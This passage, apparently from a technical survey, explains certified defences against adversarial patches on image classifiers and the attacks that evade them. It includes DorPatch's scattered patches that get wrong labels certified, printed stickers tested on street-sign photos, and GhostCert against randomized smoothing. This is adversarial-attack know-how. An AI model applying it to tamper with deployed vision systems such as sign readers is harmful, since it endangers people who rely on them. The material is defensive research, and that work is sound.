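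A defence that certifies a picture at the moment of use does not know the correct label or whether the picture is clean. The missing label is the easier problem. Levine and Feizi proved that, for any image, if the leading class is far enough ahead in the vote, no patch added to that image can change the answer. PatchCleanser's test compares the masked copies with the correct label, but its proof works for any label that all the copies share. In the CrossCert paper, Zhou and colleagues state the condition without reference to the correct label. If all copies with two masks agree on a label, double masking returns that label for every patched version of the image.

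Either test shows that the label is stable, meaning that one more patch could not change it. This is what the user wants to know about a clean picture, but it seems useless for a picture that already has a patch, because the attacker has already acted.

### From the patched picture back to the original

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, found that stability is also informative for unlabelled inputs. Let x̂ be the input and *x* the picture the camera would have taken without the patch. Let *g* be the defence and *g*(x̂) the label it returns.

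1. If x̂ has one allowed patch, it differs from *x* only inside one patch region.
2. A patch may contain any pixels, including the original ones. A second patch in the same place could therefore turn x̂ back into *x*, so *x* belongs to A(x̂).
3. If the label of x̂ is stable, *g* returns the same label for every image in A(x̂). One of these images is *x*, so *g*(x̂) = *g*(*x*).

If the input is clean, x̂ and *x* are the same image and the conclusion is trivial. Either way, the user learns what the defence would output for the unpatched image without needing to see that image.

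The argument assumes that the input has at most one patch of the allowed size, so an attacker who uses a larger patch or several patches can get wrong labels certified. Even when the assumption holds, the certificate shows only that no patch changed the label, not that the label is correct. If a defence misreads a dirty but unpatched "30" sign as "80" and the reading is stable, it will certify "80".

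An attacker can look for such pictures, so in *MRCert* Zhou and colleagues count low clean accuracy as a security weakness. It leaves more original images with a wrong label that could be certified. It is hard to judge from published results how often wrong labels are certified, because certified accuracy counts only the certified images whose label is correct.

### Why a silent detector gives less

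The same argument doesn't work for detection. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a detector's guarantee depends on its results for both the input and the clean original, and the user has only the input.

In the earlier example of the 50 km/h sign, a patch made the model output "100" for the whole image and all its masked copies, so the detector raised no alert. Nobody could tell from the patched picture alone that the clean sign would have failed the detection test.

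The absence of an alarm still rules out some attacks. One of the masks hides the patch, and under that mask the attacked input and the original are identical. If all the labels agree, the input's label must therefore be one that the classifier gives to the original under some mask. The attacker can't choose any label at will, but may find a wrong one among these. Huang and colleagues, whose PatchCensor checks every input in this way, describe its guarantee at the time of use as statistical.

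### How large a lead voting needs

A patched input gets a certificate only if its label is still stable after the attack. Zhou and colleagues illustrate voting in *CrossCert* with five pieces of a panda photograph, of which a patch can reach two. All five vote "panda". The lead of 5 is more than twice the number of pieces a patch can reach, so the clean photograph gets a certificate. After an attack, the vote may be three to two. The answer is still "panda", but a lead of 1 is too small for a certificate.

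With nine pieces and the same reach, the clean vote is nine to zero and the attacked vote is at worst seven to two. The lead of 5 is again more than 4, so the patched photograph is certified too. In general, if a patch can reach *k* votes, an input needs a lead of more than 2*k* to be certified. A clean input needs a lead of more than 4*k* to guarantee that every patched version of it will also be certified.

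Yatsura and colleagues use this idea to estimate, from clean test images alone, how many attacked inputs would get a certificate. They check whether a clean image keeps its label under any two patches. One stands for the patch already on the input and the other for the patch the certificate has to rule out.

Demasked Smoothing is a defence for semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image instead of giving the whole image one label. It makes several masked copies of the image, uses a second network to fill in the hidden areas, and takes a vote for each pixel. It certifies a pixel if all the copies agree and there are enough of them. When each patch can affect two copies, five copies are enough to certify against one patch and nine against two. Each of the nine shows only about a ninth of the image.

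With the defence, an average of 42.0% of the pixels in an ADE20K image got a correct label that survives two patches, each covering 0.1% of the image. Yatsura and colleagues call this a toy example. Against a single patch covering 0.5% of the image, the average was 46.2%.

In photograph classification, the larger lead is hard to achieve. As a baseline for *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues used the voting half of CrossCert, with bands 19 pixels wide on 224-pixel images. If a band starts at every column, a 32-pixel patch overlaps 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands. An input then needs a lead of more than 100 votes to be certified, and a clean original needs a lead of more than 200 to guarantee that all its patched versions are certified. This defence certified 41.2% of clean ImageNet photographs, but only 12.1% had the larger lead. Its clean accuracy was 71.4%, about ten points lower than PatchCURE's.

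### Why PatchCleanser's certificate disappears under attack

PatchCleanser and PatchCURE have better clean accuracy, but *MRCert* (Zhou et al.) proves that their kind of certificate fails on the inputs where users need it most. When the correct label is missing, the certificate uses *f*(x̂), the network's label for the unmasked input, instead. The input passes if every copy with two masks also gets this label.

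Suppose a clean image *x* passes, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the network's label, so that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). Let *M* be a mask that hides the patch.

- Under *M*, the patched image and the clean one are the same picture, so the network gives both the same label.
- The clean image passed, so this label is *f*(*x*).
- The patched image therefore has a masked copy whose label differs from *f*(x′), and it fails.

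Double masking still returns the correct label for x′ if *f*(*x*) is correct, but it gives the user no certificate. The user therefore cannot tell x′ from an image for which the defence has no guarantee.

Extra masks don't solve the problem. A version of PatchCleanser built to withstand two patches checks every set of four masks on the clean image. If the clean image passes, the defence returns the right label for x′ and for every version of x′ with one more patch. The label of x′ is therefore stable, but x′ still fails the test because of the same shared copy.

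The impossibility result holds fully only for the test that compares the masked copies with the whole image. CrossCert's condition requires only that the copies agree with one another, which leaves a small gap. A patch might change the label of the whole image but not of any masked copy, and the patched image would then pass. Such a patch would have to be weak, since an attacker who can change the label of a single masked copy prevents the certificate under either condition.

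### MRCert's tests with two, three and four masks

MRCert looks for a label that stays the same when it adds two more masks, because two masks can hide two patches. It labels an input as follows:

1. If every copy with two masks gets the same label as the whole image, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a copy with one mask that keeps its label under any two further masks. If there is one, return its label.
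3. Otherwise, look for a copy with two masks that keeps its label under any two further masks. If there is one, return its label.
4. Otherwise, return the network's label for the whole image.

If the network labels a 50 km/h sign correctly without masks and under any four masks, the clean sign passes step 1 and MRCert returns "50".

Now an attacker adds a patch, and the network labels the whole picture "100". The mask that hides the patch restores the label "50", so step 1 fails. The copy with this mask no longer shows the patch and keeps the label "50" under any two further masks, so it passes step 2. A copy labelled "100" can't pass, because one of the further masks hides the patch and restores "50".

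With two patches on the sign, a copy labelled "100" still can't pass step 2, because the two further masks can hide both patches. PatchCleanser adds only one further mask here, so one patch would stay visible and the label might still be "100". If no copy with one mask passes, step 3 finds a copy with both patches hidden and returns "50". So the step that gives the answer indicates how many patches the defence had to hide.

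MRCert issues a certificate if at least one of these conditions holds:

- every copy with three masks gets the same label as the whole image
- some copy with one mask keeps its label under any three further masks.

The certificate has to cover the input and every version of it with one more patch, which determines the number of masks. A clean input needs three masks, one to hide the new patch and two more for step 2. A patched input needs four, one to hide the old patch, one to hide the new patch and two more for step 3. Zhou and colleagues prove that *g* returns the same label for every image in A(x̂) if either condition holds. By Yatsura and colleagues' argument, this is also the label of the clean original. Inputs that meet neither condition get a label without a certificate.

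A clean image is "round-trip certified" if the network gives it the same label under any four masks as it does without masks. The image and every version of it with one patch then get certificates for that label.

With PatchCleanser's usual 36 masks, checking every set of up to four would require 66,711 masked copies of each image (36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905). Zhou and colleagues instead used PatchCURE with 14 narrow strips and the split after layer 6. A 32-pixel patch reaches at most three strips, so 12 masks of three strips each are enough, and they form only 793 sets of up to four.

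MRCert took 34 hours to process the ImageNet validation set on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per photograph. This time also matters in use, because a system that attaches a certificate to each answer has to run the checks on every input.

### Results on clean and patched photographs

The next table gives Zhou and colleagues' results on clean ImageNet photographs. A patch 16 pixels wide covers 0.5% of the image, and one 32 pixels wide covers 2%. The last column is the share of photographs that have the correct label and are round-trip certified.

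| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 × 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32 | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 × 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert keeps almost all of PatchCURE's clean accuracy but loses some certified accuracy, because its certificate for a clean image requires three masks instead of two. It also scores higher than voting in the last column at both patch sizes. On CIFAR-10 with the larger patch, the two are almost equal in that column (28.2% for MRCert and 28.6% for voting), but MRCert's clean accuracy is 97.6% and voting's is 89.3%.

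The round-trip figures are low because four masks together can hide much of the photograph. For a 16-pixel patch, each mask covers two strips, so four masks can hide eight of the 14. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask covers three strips, so four masks can hide 12, and the network has to recognise the object from a seventh of the photograph. For a 48-pixel patch, each mask covers four strips, so four masks can hide everything and no photograph can be round-trip certified with this network. Better training might help with the smaller patches, since Zhou and colleagues trained the network on images with at most two masks.

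They also attacked 500 ImageNet photographs, using as many random starts and steps as in their tests of detection defences, and kept the worst result for each photograph. The attack was digital and targeted the network without accounting for the masks.

| | 16 × 16, PatchCURE | 16 × 16, MRCert | 32 × 32, PatchCURE | 32 × 32, MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 67.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 49.0% |
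| Correct label and certificate | 12.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 24.8% |
| The same, among photographs the network mislabels | 0% | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% |

With the smaller patch, the network alone labelled 14.6% of the photographs correctly. MRCert's 35.1% is therefore a share of the other 427 photographs, or about 150 of them. The corresponding figure on ImageNette, which has only ten classes, was 88.1%.

PatchCURE's zeros in the last row follow from the definition of its certificate. The version tested here requires the defence's label to equal the network's label for the whole image. On these photographs the network's label is wrong, so PatchCURE cannot give a correct label with a certificate. Its 12.8% in the row above comes entirely from photographs on which the network kept the correct label. PatchCURE labels more of the patched photographs correctly than MRCert does, so users who don't need a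 certificate are better off with PatchCURE.

A better attack could make MRCert issue fewer certificates, but it couldn't make any of them false as long as the input has only one allowed patch. The round-trip figures from the clean photographs show that, for a 16-pixel patch, at least 38.7% of all photographs keep the correct label and a certificate under any attack, compared with 44.2% under this one. All these figures come from Zhou and colleagues, including those for the rival defences, and they didn't run the attack against voting.

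Most inputs don't get a certificate. Against a 32-pixel patch, MRCert labels 41.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly but can't certify them, slightly more than the share it certifies. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a system that acts only on certified labels needs a fallback for more than half of its ordinary inputs.

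## Attacks with patches outside the assumed region

A patch certificate is a theorem about every image in A(x), so no attack within the threat model can change a certified label. If an allowed patch did change one, either the proof would be wrong or the program would not implement the procedure in the proof. For example, a program whose masks are one pixel too narrow would issue certificates that the theorem doesn't support.

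The published proofs for PatchGuard and for Lyu and colleagues' CertMask have gaps. CertMask's rule can return a wrong label even when enough masks cover every patch, and PatchGuard's test can wrongly certify an image when its threshold lies between 0 and 1. The counterexamples use invented labels and scores, not patches on real photographs.

An attacker can also get around the guarantee by using patches that the threat model excludes. Someone tampering with a sign can use several stickers instead of one square one, as Eykholt and colleagues did on a stop sign in 2017. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) scattered small patches over the whole image, which made PatchCleanser return wrong labels and certify many of them.

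### Certified mistakes

DorPatch changes a fixed share of the pixels, in pieces of at least 7 × 7 pixels. On a 224 × 224 image, 3% of the pixels is enough for 30 such pieces. A single square of that area would be 39 pixels wide, so one of PatchCleanser's 69 × 69 masks would cover it completely. If the pieces are spread over the image, the same mask leaves most of them uncovered.

He and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network but no knowledge of the defence. They used the ResNet that PatchCleanser's developers had trained on masked images, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it labels correctly. For comparison, they ran two older attacks: RP2, the method behind the stickers on the stop sign, and LaVAN, which puts a single patch in a random place. The table shows the results when PatchCleanser uses masks sized for a square patch covering 3% of the image.

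| Attack | Pixels changed | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy with PatchCleanser | Wrong label with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DorPatch | 3% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| DorPatch | 6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 87.1% |
| RP2 | 3% | 0.0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| RP2 | 6% | 0.0% | 25.8% | 2.7% |
| RP2 | 12% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| LaVAN | 3% | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
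| LaVAN | 6% | 1.2% | 82.8% | 0.0% |
| LaVAN | 12% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.0% |

When DorPatch changes 3% of the pixels, 49.8% of the photographs get a certificate for a wrong label and at most 10.2% get one for the correct label, so at least 83% of the certified labels are wrong. Certificates also don't become rarer under attack. Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCleanser with this kind of network certifies 50.0% of clean ImageNet photographs, which is about 61% of those it labels correctly. When DorPatch changed 12% of the pixels, 87.1% of the photographs got certificates for wrong labels.

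PatchCleanser can certify these wrong labels because its test for unlabelled inputs requires only that the labels agree under every pair of masks, and DorPatch still produces the wrong label when the masks are applied. The certificate is still true in a narrow sense, since adding one square patch of the allowed size could not change the label. But it does not cover the original photograph, because no single allowed patch could turn the attacked image back into it.

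Zhou and colleagues proved that PatchCleanser's certificate disappears when an allowed patch changes the network's label, which is consistent with LaVAN's zeros at 3%. DorPatch avoids losing the certificate because no mask hides all its pieces and restores the original label.

Larger masks help little. With masks sized for a 12% patch, accuracy under the 3% attack was 11.2%, and PatchCleanser certified wrong labels for 38.1% of the photographs. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. With a 3% attack and masks sized for a 3% patch, accuracy was 13.2%, and PatchCleanser certified wrong labels for 40.6% of the images.

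The attacker can also choose the wrong label in advance. When He and colleagues picked a random target label for each ImageNet photograph and changed 3% of the pixels, the attack produced that label in 91.0% of cases, with or without PatchCleanser. Such attacks need more visible changes, on average almost four times as large as those needed to cause any wrong label.

### Why scattering alone is not enough

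RP2 also uses scattered stickers, but at 3% it left PatchCleanser with 56.4% accuracy and almost no certified mistakes. A mask that hides some of the stickers often spoils the effect of the others, because the stickers are designed to work together.

He and colleagues say that RP2 cannot evade PatchCleanser. Their results support this for certificates but not for predicted labels, since RP2 reduced accuracy to 16.7% when it changed 12% of the pixels. Getting a wrong label certified is harder than causing one, because the network must output that label under every pair of masks.

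To find out which properties matter, He and colleagues removed parts of their method and repeated the 3% attack. Without the part that makes the patch withstand partial covering, PatchCleanser's accuracy rose to 86.7% and the certified mistakes disappeared. Without the part that spreads the pieces evenly, accuracy stayed at 9.0% and certified mistakes fell only slightly, to 47.5%. Spreading the pieces evenly mattered more against larger masks. With masks sized for a 12% patch, removing that part reduced certified mistakes from 38.1% to 26.9%.

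Training on masked images may help such an attack. PatchCleanser needs a network whose labels don't change when part of the image is hidden, and that stability could preserve a wrong label as well as a correct one.

Attackers do need access to the network. When He and colleagues designed a 6% attack against one network and tried it on another, it succeeded on 45.3% of the images. They suggest keeping the network secret as the best protection for now, but a certificate is supposed to hold even against an attacker who knows it.

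### The attack on printed signs

To test whether the attack works outside a computer, He and colleagues took two ImageNet photographs of street signs that PatchCleanser labelled correctly and certified. They printed the photographs and fixed them to a wall, then cut out printed pieces of the patch and stuck them on the photographs. The pieces covered up to 12% of the image and looked like green stains around the edge of the sign.

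They filmed the prints with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres away, at angles of up to 30 degrees and in different light, and tested 1,000 frames. For comparison, they used IAP, an attack that blends a single patch into the picture.

| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under IAP | Accuracy under DorPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| PatchCleanser, masks for a 3% patch | 100.0% | 91.4% | 2.4% |
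| PatchCleanser, masks for a 6% patch | 100.0% | 90.4% | 1.4% |
| PatchCleanser, masks for a 12% patch | 100.0% | 66.4% | 2.1% |

The test shows that separate pieces can still have an effect after printing, cutting and filming. It doesn't show how often this would work on a road, because the 1,000 frames come from only two flat prints at close range, and He and colleagues cropped each frame to the picture. They also report only accuracy for this test, not how many wrong labels PatchCleanser certified.

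Preparing the scattered patch took about 30 minutes, compared with 5 for the single patch. Most of that time was spent cutting. Sticking the pieces on took only one or two minutes with a printed guide for placement.

### Whether every defence against a confined patch can be evaded

He et al. argue that attacks like DorPatch can in practice evade every certified defence that assumes a confined patch. They reason that such a defence can hide or discount only a small part of the image without losing too much clean accuracy, and that an attacker can always spread the pieces of the patch over a larger part. They tested only one certified defence, PatchCleanser, so their claim about the others depends on this argument.

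The window formula makes the claim plausible for defences with small receptive fields. In BagNet-17, each 7 × 7 piece can affect up to ⌈(7 + 17 − 1)/8⌉ = 3 features in each direction, or 9 in all. Thirty separate pieces can therefore affect up to 270 of the 676 features, while a single square patch of the same total area can affect at most 49.

A vote over vertical bands is even more exposed. If a 224-pixel-wide image has 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide, a piece 7 pixels wide overlaps 25 of them. Nine pieces in suitable columns can reach every band while covering less than 1% of the pixels. These counts show only that the proofs can't cover such an attack, and an attacker would still have to find pixels that change the result.

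Xiang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if a mask covers the whole patch. DorPatch's images don't meet that condition, so the attack doesn't disprove the theorem. In practice, though, someone who relies on a certificate needs a reason to believe that attackers will use a single patch, and the half hour it takes to cut out the pieces is unlikely to deter them.

A guarantee also doesn't show that a defence will do better than others against attacks outside its threat model. Local Gradients Smoothing, which has no proof and which Chiang and colleagues broke in 2020, kept 35.9% accuracy against DorPatch on 3% of the pixels. PatchCleanser, a certified defence, kept 10.2%, though with a different network. According to He and colleagues, their attack did comparatively badly against smoothing because they hadn't designed it for that defence.

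Some attacks with scattered patches would defeat any defence that uses only the image's pixels. In the earlier example of speed limits in digital-clock digits, two separate stickers could add both left-hand strokes to a "30" and turn it into an exact copy of a genuine "80". If each stroke is 10 pixels wide and 50 long, the two stickers together cover only 2% of a 224 × 224 image. A single square patch with the same total area would be about 32 pixels wide, too small to cover either stroke.

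### Masks for several patches

Recovery from *K* patches requires 2*K* masks on each copy, so the number of copies to check grows quickly with *K*. With 36 masks to choose from, there are 630 sets of two distinct masks for one patch, 58,905 sets of four for two patches and 1,947,792 sets of six for three.

He and colleagues give larger numbers, about 198,000 for two patches and 25.5 million for three. For two patches, they combine every pair of masks with every other pair. This counts most copies more than once, because the same four masks can be split into two pairs in three ways.

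Certification is slow even without the duplicates. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCleanser takes almost 3 seconds to certify an image against one patch. At the same speed, certifying an image would take nearly five minutes for two patches and almost three hours for three.

More masks also hide more of the image. Xiang and colleagues certified 95.6% of 500 ImageNette photographs against one patch covering 2% of the image, and 89.2% against two patches covering 1% each. The drop is much larger on ImageNet.

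Zhou and colleagues point out that certifying PatchCURE against two patches requires the same condition as their round-trip certificate. The round-trip figures for ImageNet (38.7% for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel ones) therefore also apply to an attacker with two patches. At 48 pixels, neither PatchCURE nor a vote over bands certifies any photograph. The original BagNet-based version of PatchCURE certifies no photographs against two patches of any size.

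He and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with two masks at a time, but only in the first round, because doing so in the second would have taken too long. With masks sized for 3% patches, accuracy under the 3% attack rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Under the 6% attack it rose from 1.2% to 3.1%. They didn't measure how many wrong labels this version would certify.

Adding more masks is unlikely to solve the problem. Sixteen masks of 69 × 69 pixels can cover a whole 224 × 224 image, so using masks of this size to hide pieces scattered across the image would leave little to classify. Masks of 7 × 7 pixels would hide much less, but the defender doesn't know where to put them. On a grid of 32 × 32 cells, there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose the cells that 30 pieces occupy.

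MRCert's certificate assumes at most one patch on the input. Zhou and colleagues describe how to extend MRCert to several patches, but they leave tests with more and larger patches to future work.

Another approach is to limit the number of changed pixels but not their location. Chiang and colleagues reported preliminary certified results against such sparse attacks in 2020, and Levine and Feizi's earlier method, which keeps a few randomly chosen pixels, has the same purpose. Such a guarantee would cover DorPatch if it allowed for enough changed pixels. On a 224 × 224 image, 3% is about 1,500 pixels.

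### Training against attacks

A defender can also train the network on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. This gives no certificate but may make attacks harder. He et al. tested DorPatch on two CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained this way, one on faint changes to all the pixels and the other on patches of 11 × 11 pixels. The table gives accuracy under attack with four different proportions of the pixels changed.

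| Network | Training | 1.5% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN28-4 | ordinary | 10.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| WRN28-4 | faint changes | 70.7% | 57.3% | 31.4% | 13.0% |
| ResNet110 | ordinary | 11.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet110 | rectangular patches | 64.7% | 29.6% | 7.0% | 0.9% |

Both kinds of training helped against small attacks, and training on faint changes helped more. This may be because DorPatch also limits the overall strength of its changes to keep them inconspicuous, so they resemble faint changes more than an ordinary patch does. The networks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. An attacker willing to use visible stickers might do better than these figures suggest.

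He and colleagues expect training on DorPatch's own images to work better, but they think it would take a lot of computation and didn't try it. For signs with words, they suggest checking the classifier's answer with a program that reads text, so an attacker would have to fool both.

### Wrong assumptions about size and shape

The theorem also does not cover a single patch that is larger than the defender assumed. PatchCleanser's 36 masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide, and most of them start 33 pixels apart. A 33-pixel patch still fits inside a mask at most positions, but if it starts at pixel 32, 65, 98 or 131 along either axis, every mask leaves at least one row or column of its pixels visible. This happens at 1,520 of its 36,864 positions, or 4%. The attacker can choose one of these positions, so the guarantee does not hold for 33-pixel patches.

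An attack can still fail when the guarantee doesn't hold. With masks sized for a 3% patch, PatchCleanser's accuracy under LaVAN fell from 89.1% for a 3% patch to 76.2% for a 12% patch. With masks sized for a 12% patch, it was 81.6%. LaVAN doesn't take the defence into account, and an attack that relied mainly on the part of the patch left visible by the masks would probably succeed more often.

Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser's clean accuracy barely changes as the overestimate grows, while its certified accuracy falls gradually. Masks designed for a 64 × 64 patch also cover every 32 × 32 patch, so they certify at least 46.1% of ImageNet images against the smaller patch, compared with 62.1% for masks designed for that size.

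In *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) call it impractical to require the patch size in advance, and propose a certified defence intended to work without that information.

A patch with a different shape from the one assumed causes the same problem. A mask designed for a square patch can't cover a strip of the same area that runs across the whole image. Extending PatchCleanser to protect against any rectangle of up to 1% of the image lowered its certified accuracy from 96.6% to 91.8% on ImageNette and from 92.6% to 82.6% on CIFAR-10. Chiang and colleagues tested their interval-bound defence on several shapes and found that robustness carried over surprisingly well from one shape to another.

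The defender has to measure the patch in the image the classifier receives, where the patch may affect pixels outside its outline. JPEG compression, for example, processes an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and a change to one pixel can alter its whole block. If a camera compresses a photo that contains the patch, a square patch 32 pixels wide that isn't aligned with the blocks overlaps five blocks across and five down, so it can change a square 40 pixels wide. Masks sized for 32-pixel patches are then too small. Light that a sticker reflects onto the rest of a sign would also change pixels that the proof treats as fixed.

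### Spoofed certificates in randomized smoothing

Attackers have also obtained certificates for wrong labels from defences against faint changes to the whole image. Randomized smoothing, in its usual form, takes its vote over copies of the image with random noise on every pixel. It measures a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, and certifies that no change smaller than the radius

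R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

alters the label. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common labels. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. In practice the defence estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

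Shadow Attack (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) makes a large but smooth change to an image, moving it far into the region that the classifier assigns to a wrong label. The classifier then gives noisy copies of the image that same label, and the defence certifies it with a large radius.

GhostCert, the attack Vo, Haq and colleagues present in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), achieves the same with smaller changes, concentrated in the parts of the image that most influence the network. In one example, the clean image had a certified radius of 0.40. Shadow Attack changed the image by 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label, while GhostCert changed it by 4 and obtained a radius of 1.23.

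The two certificates in the GhostCert example are consistent. All images within 0.40 of the original have one label, and all images within 1.23 of the attacked version have another. These regions would overlap only if the two images were less than 1.63 apart, and they are 4 apart. Vo and colleagues say that their attack doesn't invalidate the certificates.

The tests used 100 ImageNet photographs for each defence and noise level. Against a group of three networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert changed the label on almost all of the photographs, and Shadow Attack on about 40%. When the attacker needed a certificate for one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and Shadow Attack on just over 20%. If the permitted change was too small for this, GhostCert often made the defence abstain instead, in one setting on 84% of the photographs.

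These attacks use a different threat model from DorPatch's and do not show how well masks or small receptive fields work. But they exploit the same mistake of reading a certificate of stability as evidence that the label is correct. Vo and colleagues warn against this even when the radius is large. In their example, the wrong label had three times the radius of the correct one.
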